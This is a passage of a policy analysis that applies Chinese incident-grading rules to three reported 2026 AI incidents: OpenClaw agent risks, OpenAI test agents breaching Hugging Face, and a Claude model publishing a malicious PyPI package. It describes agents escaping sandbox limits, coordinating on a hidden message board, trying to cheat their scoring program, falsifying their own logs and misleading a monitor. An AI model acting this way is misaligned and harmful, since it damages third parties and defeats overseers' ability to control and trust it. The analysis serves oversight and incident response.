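The developer would usually hold the figures needed to calculate the doubling time, and it could delay a second count or report only the first. Officials could get some evidence from cloud providers, which can look for rogue copies of a model on their own computers, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The number of affected servers they find each hour would give officials a growth rate that didn't come from the developer.

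## Three AI incidents put through the scales

Three AI incidents from 2026 look minor if officials count only the damage and much more serious if they consider what could have followed. The first happened in China. The other two involved American companies, and the grades below assume all the computers in those two cases were in China, so that Chinese rules would have applied.

No Chinese authority is known to have given any of the three incidents an event grade, a warning colour or a response level, so the grades below are unofficial. Grades for realised harm use the thresholds set by CAC and MIIT. Grades for potential harm are based on the grade of incident that could plausibly have followed and, where the developers have published enough detail, the number of safeguards still working.

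### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that operates a computer on instructions in ordinary language. Its logo is a red lobster, and Chinese users call it the "AI lobster", according to China Daily (2026). It needs very broad permissions to work, including access to files and the ability to run commands and install extensions.

MIIT first warned about the AI agent OpenClaw on 5 February, after finding users who ran it with inadequate security settings (StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*). On 10 March the national emergency team, CNCERT, issued a risk alert that called the default settings "extremely fragile". By then the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation. CNCERT also warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or production data, and that malicious plugins could steal keys or give criminals control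 of the computer (Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral*, 2026).

MIIT's vulnerability database followed with a list of "six dos and six don'ts" for using the OpenClaw agent, published in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*. The list advised companies to keep the agent away from key production systems and bar unapproved copies from their internal networks. It advised developers not to give the agent administrator rights and to have a person approve important operations. Some items are worded as prohibitions, but the document is a set of recommendations, so it did not itself ban OpenClaw.

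It is hard to find a single OpenClaw event to grade. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that improper installation and use had already caused some serious security problems by 10 March. No official count of victims, stolen records or losses is known. An agent's deletion of a user's mailbox would be a general incident at most.

The combined harm could have been much greater. A university safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, puts the number of installations exposed to the internet at more than 340,000 worldwide. If 1% of these, about 3,400, were in China and each held records on 300 people, attackers could have reached about 1.02 million people's data. That would be just enough for the large grade, but only if officials treated the thefts as one event. Doing so would be reasonable if a single malicious plugin had stolen the data from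 all 3,400 installations, but if unrelated thieves had broken into them one by one, each theft would be graded general. It is unclear from the published thresholds how to add up small incidents with a common cause.

Under MIIT's method, these are the colours that the facts could have justified as they came out:

| Date (2026) | New information | Colour the facts could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT finds users with inadequate security settings | Blue |
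| 10 March | CNCERT reports surging use and weak default settings | Yellow |
| 13 March | A Ministry of Public Security centre warns that many installations are directly exposed to the internet | Yellow |
| 22 March | CNCERT and an industry association publish security guidelines | Yellow, until checks show that users have followed them |

The last two dates come from Cui (2026). Factories are a possible exception. A national research centre for industrial information security warned that the agent could ignore an operator's commands and issue wrong ones, stopping production lines, damaging equipment or causing accidents (Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*). If inspectors had found the agent running the controls of several large plants, orange would have been defensible for that sector.

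The research centre called its notice a "risk warning" (风险预警), using the same word for "warning" as the Emergency Response Law, but neither the title nor the opening account of the risks gives a colour. A factory manager who received this notice and CNCERT's alert in the same month had no colour to show which was more urgent. The authorities still did much of what a yellow warning requires by consulting experts and publishing advice. A colour might have added little except a duty on companies to monitor the risk and report back.

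A national response level would have been premature, because no large attack had happened or was known to be imminent. Level III would have made sense once a malicious plugin was spreading between companies. To choose with more confidence, officials would have needed to know how many of the exposed computers were in China, what they controlled and whether attackers were already using them. One confirmed case of the agent completely shutting down a piece of critical infrastructure for ten minutes could have changed the choice of level, because that incident alone would have been large under CAC's guide.

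### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what its models could do. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

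Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their test, so they could cheat it.

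The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also changed a private source code repository, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

CAC's thresholds don't count servers entered or code copied, so the known damage makes this a general incident. Its cost could easily raise the grade to large, which starts at a direct loss of 5 million yuan. METR's investigation used free computing credits worth about $400,000, or 2.8 million yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar. An outside investigation may not count as a direct loss, but Hugging Face also had to rebuild servers, and OpenAI rebuilt a computing cluster.

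Officials could have graded the potential harm by counting four safeguards: the barrier to the internet, the separation between agents, the monitoring, and OpenAI's ability to stop the test. The table below applies the safeguard count from the previous section to what people knew on each date.

| Date (2026) | What people knew | Realised harm | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None | Large |
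| 27 June | An alert had led staff to a test whose agents were probing the internal network | None | Large |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service, which had gone down | General | Large |
| 7 July | OpenAI had made repairs and resumed the tests | General | General |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had found autonomous agents in several clusters but didn't know whose they were | General | Especially major |
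| 20 July | OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own and begun shutting down the test | General | Large |
| 29 July | OpenAI had shut down the last known model of the family involved | General | General |

These grades assume that the model belongs in the most dangerous class. Its behaviour supports this assumption, though nobody has shown that it could have broken into a better-defended target such as a power grid.

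Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June the on-call staff worked out that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and a way into the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. If potential harm had put the event at level III under MIIT's plan, the local regulator, rather than the company, would have decided two weeks before the attack whether to stop the test.

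The drop on 7 July shows how an event can be downgraded too early. OpenAI's repairs had wiped the message board as a side effect, but the managers leading the response didn't know how important the board was. The agents rebuilt it the next day. A regulator who relied on the company's account would have made the same mistake. A lower grade should therefore require proof that the safeguards work again, such as a supervised repeat of the original test.

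By 16 July Hugging Face had driven the attackers out of its systems, but it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. Nobody could show that anyone was able to stop the agents. Even OpenAI didn't know the agents were its own, and it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. A red warning to other platforms and a level I response would have been justified for these four days, especially since agents gained administrator control of a cluster inside OpenAI on 19 July.

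The two companies connected their incidents on 20 July, when passwords that OpenAI had found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI made its role public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). A regulator that had received a report from each company might have noticed the link earlier. But both incidents would be graded "general" by realised harm, so it isn't clear that either company would have had to report to CAC. The National Overall Plan's early-reporting rule could have applied if someone had recognised that the event might become major.

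In hindsight, the danger was greatest from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, over a weekend, the agents went from running commands on one server to having high-level control in several clusters. The only safeguard left was OpenAI's ability to stop the test, and nobody used it. This supports grading the attack as a whole as major, with an orange warning and a level II response.

The number of agents would have been a poor guide to how fast the event was growing. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. If that took four hours, the number was doubling about every 43 minutes and at that rate would have reached 1,200 about three hours later. Reaching 1,200 took days, partly because agents could join only after OpenAI launched them, and it launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

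Officials would also have had to be careful with the logs. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check those records. METR found some successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. It also had to leave much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A grade should therefore rest on records that the agents can't alter, and the victim may have the best ones. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours with the help of AI. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Chinese technical support teams would want such a model ready in advance.

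The most important missing facts are the total cost and the number of people whose data the agents obtained. The incident would have been graded large if they had obtained a million people's records, and major if they had obtained ten million. If the state had designated Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, a half-hour outage of its main functions would also have been enough for the large grade.

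### The software package that ran on 15 systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it checked 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the test.

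The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security system removed it automatically. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

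Judged by the harm that occurred, this is a general incident. Fifteen computers are far too few to reach a threshold by themselves, and Anthropic has not given a financial loss or a number of people affected. But Anthropic said in a later assessment that the model had next entered a database belonging to the security company. If that database held a million people's personal data and the model had taken it, the incident would be graded large.

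Potential harm supports the large grade, a yellow warning to companies that install packages automatically, and a level III response. The barrier to the internet had never worked, Anthropic had turned off its usual cyber safeguards for the test, and nobody was monitoring the run in real time. But Anthropic could still have ended the run, and the registry did remove the package. The package was also named after a fictional company's software, so few real developers had a reason to install it. At 15 installations an hour, it would have been installed 360 times in a day if it had stayed up, with many of those installations probably by scanners. If the model had hidden the same code in a popular package, the major grade would have been a more sensible starting point.

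These grades would have come too late to help during the hour that mattered. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified three incidents, including this one, by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time of its disclosure it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins. The package was long gone by then, and the remaining danger was that the stolen credentials might still work.

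A grade of "large" would have given most companies four hours to report the incident after becoming aware of it, but it isn't clear which company would have had to report. CAC's reporting duty falls most naturally on the operator of the damaged network. Anthropic could have argued that it had no incident to report because its own systems were unharmed, and the security company could not have reported a break-in it didn't know about. OpenAI would have had a weaker argument, since its agents damaged its own network as well as Hugging Face's.

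In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, partly because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Further tests changed Anthropic's view of the danger, and it concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer types of monitor would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into treating nothing as real. A monitor that can be misled this way shouldn't count as a separate safeguard.

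These findings are mainly evidence about what the model might do next time, so they matter more for the warning than for the grade of the original event. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. If a developer planned to run any of these models in a similar test, an orange warning to that developer and its testing partners would be reasonable until they had proved that the test was sealed off.

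Officials would also need to know who owned the other 14 systems and whether the model had obtained anything from them. In August, Anthropic found that its first search had missed some test runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. That incident had a different target and would get its own grade, but a regulator who had seen both reports would have had reason to inspect the testing partner, which built all the tests involved.

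### The results compared

The table gives the highest grade that potential harm could justify in each case. The warning colours and response levels follow from that grade.

| Case | Realised harm | Potential harm | Warning level | Response level | Fact most likely to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No single event; general for individual incidents | Large | Yellow | None, or III if an attack was spreading | Whether one attacker had reached many of the exposed computers |
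| Hugging Face | General, probably large once costs are known | Major; especially major from 16 to 20 July | Orange; red from 16 to 20 July | II; I from 16 to 20 July | Number of people whose data the agents obtained |
| Software package | General | Large | Yellow | III | Contents of the security company's database |

The gap for OpenClaw exists because the weakness was widespread but no large attack on it is known. The public figures don't show whether attackers mostly left the exposed computers alone or victims didn't notice the attacks. A survey of a few hundred exposed computers in China would have narrowed the gap within days.

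The gap is widest for Hugging Face because most of what the agents did was gain access, which CAC's thresholds don't measure. Administrator control of a cluster does no damage until someone uses it, but it lets an attacker copy or change almost everything there. CAC could reduce the gap by adding a threshold for control of systems that many other organisations depend on. It could grade such control as large as soon as an operator confirms it, and Hugging Face could have confirmed it from its own logs. No threshold would have removed the additional gap between 16 and 20 July, which arose because it wasn't known who was running the agents.

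For the software package, the gap exists mostly because the registry removed the package quickly, which Anthropic had no part in. Anthropic's own judgements also differed depending on whether it was assessing impact or behaviour. In July it considered another of the incidents the most serious in its impact, because an older model had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. When it later assessed the models' behaviour, the package concerned it most.
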